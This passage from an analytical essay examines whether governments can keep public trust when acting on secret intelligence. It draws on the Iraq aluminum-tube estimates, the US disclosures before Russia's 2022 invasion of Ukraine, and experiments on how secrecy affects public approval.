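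The committee concluded that the available information indicated the tubes were for rockets. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion reached the same conclusion about the tubes. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quoted the committee's broader finding that the estimate's conclusions were "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting".

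Secrecy was only part of the problem. The WMD Commission blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis, and found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. On March 7, 2003, the head of the international inspectors publicly told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, but the invasion still began within two weeks.

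But secrecy made it easier for officials to choose what the public heard. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials publicly played down dissent from the State and Energy departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the committee when it finished its work, as saying the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted.

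Officials acting against a company could avoid this failure at little risk, since they can often disclose that their own specialists disagree without revealing a source. If the government had said publicly that its centrifuge experts thought the tubes were for rockets, readers could have judged much better how far to trust the estimate.

### The case for keeping the evidence secret

A government can slowly rebuild public trust, but if it releases intelligence, it may lose the source for good. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, points out that each declassified report identifies a person or organization that the United States is secretly watching. The target can then improve its security, even if officials vetted the text carefully. In the worst case, the target finds and kills the informant.

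Some warnings based on secret evidence are correct. If officials acted only on evidence they could publish, they would have to ignore some real dangers, and the people they failed to protect would have good reason to complain. The public might trust the government even less if it learned after a disaster that officials had known of the danger and done nothing than if they had acted on secret evidence.

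Elected officials can also examine secrets on the public's behalf. Voters already rely on representatives to study matters that voters have no time to follow, and a classified file is in some ways a harder example. Representatives' word is most convincing when it goes against their interest. Sara Jacobs and Jim Himes opposed the TikTok bill in the House but did not deny that China posed a threat. Both knew the intelligence and had a reason to attack a weak case, so their acceptance of the threat is better evidence for an outsider than the votes of members who supported the bill.

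This is a strong argument, but it depends on members of Congress doing more than listening to a briefing. Congress had access to the 2002 estimate, with its dissents, before it voted to authorize war. Members may lack the time or knowledge to judge which agency's engineers are right. Their review would give the public better reason to trust a decision if they had heard someone with a security clearance argue against the government's case, as British judges hear special advocates, and could say afterward whether the evidence persuaded them.

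### Intelligence releases before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States tried to persuade others without revealing its sources. It first warned its allies in private. In mid-November 2021, Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, told NATO members in Brussels that Russia might be planning a large invasion. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her assessment, but French and German officials doubted it, and the United States would not share all of its evidence.

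The aluminum tubes and the other mistakes about Iraq were part of the reason allies doubted the warning, which proved accurate. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, quotes a European foreign minister who told Secretary of State Antony Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003". The minister had believed the Americans then. Nearly two decades later, they were again asking allies to take their word, since they often obscured where their most sensitive intelligence came from. John Foreman, the British defense attaché in Moscow, called the reluctance to trust the two governments "definitely a legacy of Iraq".

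President Biden then decided to make some of the intelligence public. Officials submitted the classified information they wanted to use, and intelligence experts told them which parts they could release without exposing a source. Jones describes what followed:

| Date | What American officials revealed |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2021 | A plan for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, with a map and satellite photographs |
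| January 14, 2022 | Russian operatives in place to stage a false attack on Russia's own side |
| January 20 | Four Ukrainian officials who were working for Russia |
| January 28 | Russian stockpiles of blood and construction of field hospitals |
| February 3 | A plan to film a fake atrocity as a pretext for war |
| February 11 | An invasion possible "any day now" |

Outsiders could check some of the American claims. Commercial satellites showed the troops gathering, and the central prediction would soon prove true or false. The claim about the film was harder to test, because if Russia never released it, the American announcement might have stopped the plan, or the plan might never have existed.

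Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the main warning right. Stanford CISAC's *Open Secrets* says the intelligence releases helped the United States rally allies quickly. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, agrees that they helped unite the West but notes that they did not deter Russia.

Disclosure persuaded fewer people before the invasion than this success might suggest. The French and German services still thought the troop buildup was a bluff. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said his side had the same information about the troops but a different view of what President Putin was thinking. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also doubted that sharing any of the withheld evidence would have changed the allies' minds. More evidence can't settle a disagreement about what someone intends, and intent is often the main question when officials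 fear what a company might do. People probably came to believe the United States mainly because it had made a specific prediction in public and the prediction came true.

After about a month of briefings, the allies who doubted the American view of Russia's intentions agreed to start planning in case it was right. They could accept this because planning required little of them and they could stop if the danger passed. Similarly, a short pause in an AI training run would require less public trust than a permanent ban.

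Selective disclosure can also mislead. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* criticizes, in its title, releases in which officials choose what to reveal. Before the Iraq war, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented selected intelligence to the UN. The WMD Commission found that he had used material from a source whom the government had officially discredited almost a year earlier. His audience could not independently catch that mistake, whereas in 2022 anyone could buy a satellite photograph of the Russian army.

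The CIA and MI6 predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but wrongly expected Russia to win quickly. When the agencies next warn of a war, people could reasonably trust their account of troop movements more than their forecast of how the war would go.

### What surveys and experiments show

Americans do not generally distrust intelligence agencies for being secretive. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (2020) reports a survey of 1,000 people from the summer of 2018. In it, 59% said the agencies play a vital role in warning against foreign threats and contribute to national security, 9% called them a threat to civil liberties, and 12% thought they were no longer necessary. The other 20% had no opinion or did not know enough to give one. The survey measured support for the agencies in general, not for any particular secret decision.

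*Why So Secretive* reports three online experiments that Myrick ran in November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults, to separate what people think of secrecy from whether they expect an operation to succeed. A poll on a particular secret operation can't easily do this, since people may oppose the operation only because they expect it to fail. Every participant read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government told the public about its intervention in one crisis and kept it secret in the other. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the intervention had worked, and rated it again.

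Before participants knew the operation's outcome, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments. In the third, approval fell by about 0.9 points when participants read that the government had kept the operation secret even though military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome.

Secrecy mattered much less once participants knew the result, lowering approval by about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points in the three experiments. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in each. Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who learned the result before giving any rating. Success again affected approval at least four times as much as secrecy did.

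These results suggest that the public will forgive a good deal of secrecy if it serves a purpose and the policy works. Pointless secrecy damages trust more. This is a reason to worry about cases like *Reynolds*, and about the many unclassified documents that the government withheld from Ralls and later released with little objection.

Maxey and Butler (2025) argue in *Documents and democracy* that abusing classified documents undermines both approval of the president and confidence in democratic institutions.

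Openness doesn't reliably raise trust either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) ran two survey experiments on openness and trust in government agencies, and the results went against their expectations. They concluded that the popular belief that transparency increases trust needs more critical examination. Disclosure may show people something they dislike. A government that reveals a weak case against a company should lose some trust, and the public would be better informed.

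None of these experiments tested a secret case against a company. Myrick's participants judged military and financial intervention abroad, and they rated how much they approved of it, not whether they had good reason to accept it. They also learned for certain whether the policy had succeeded. The public may never know for certain whether blocking a purchase or halting a training run succeeded, so even a correct decision may not restore any of the trust lost through secrecy.
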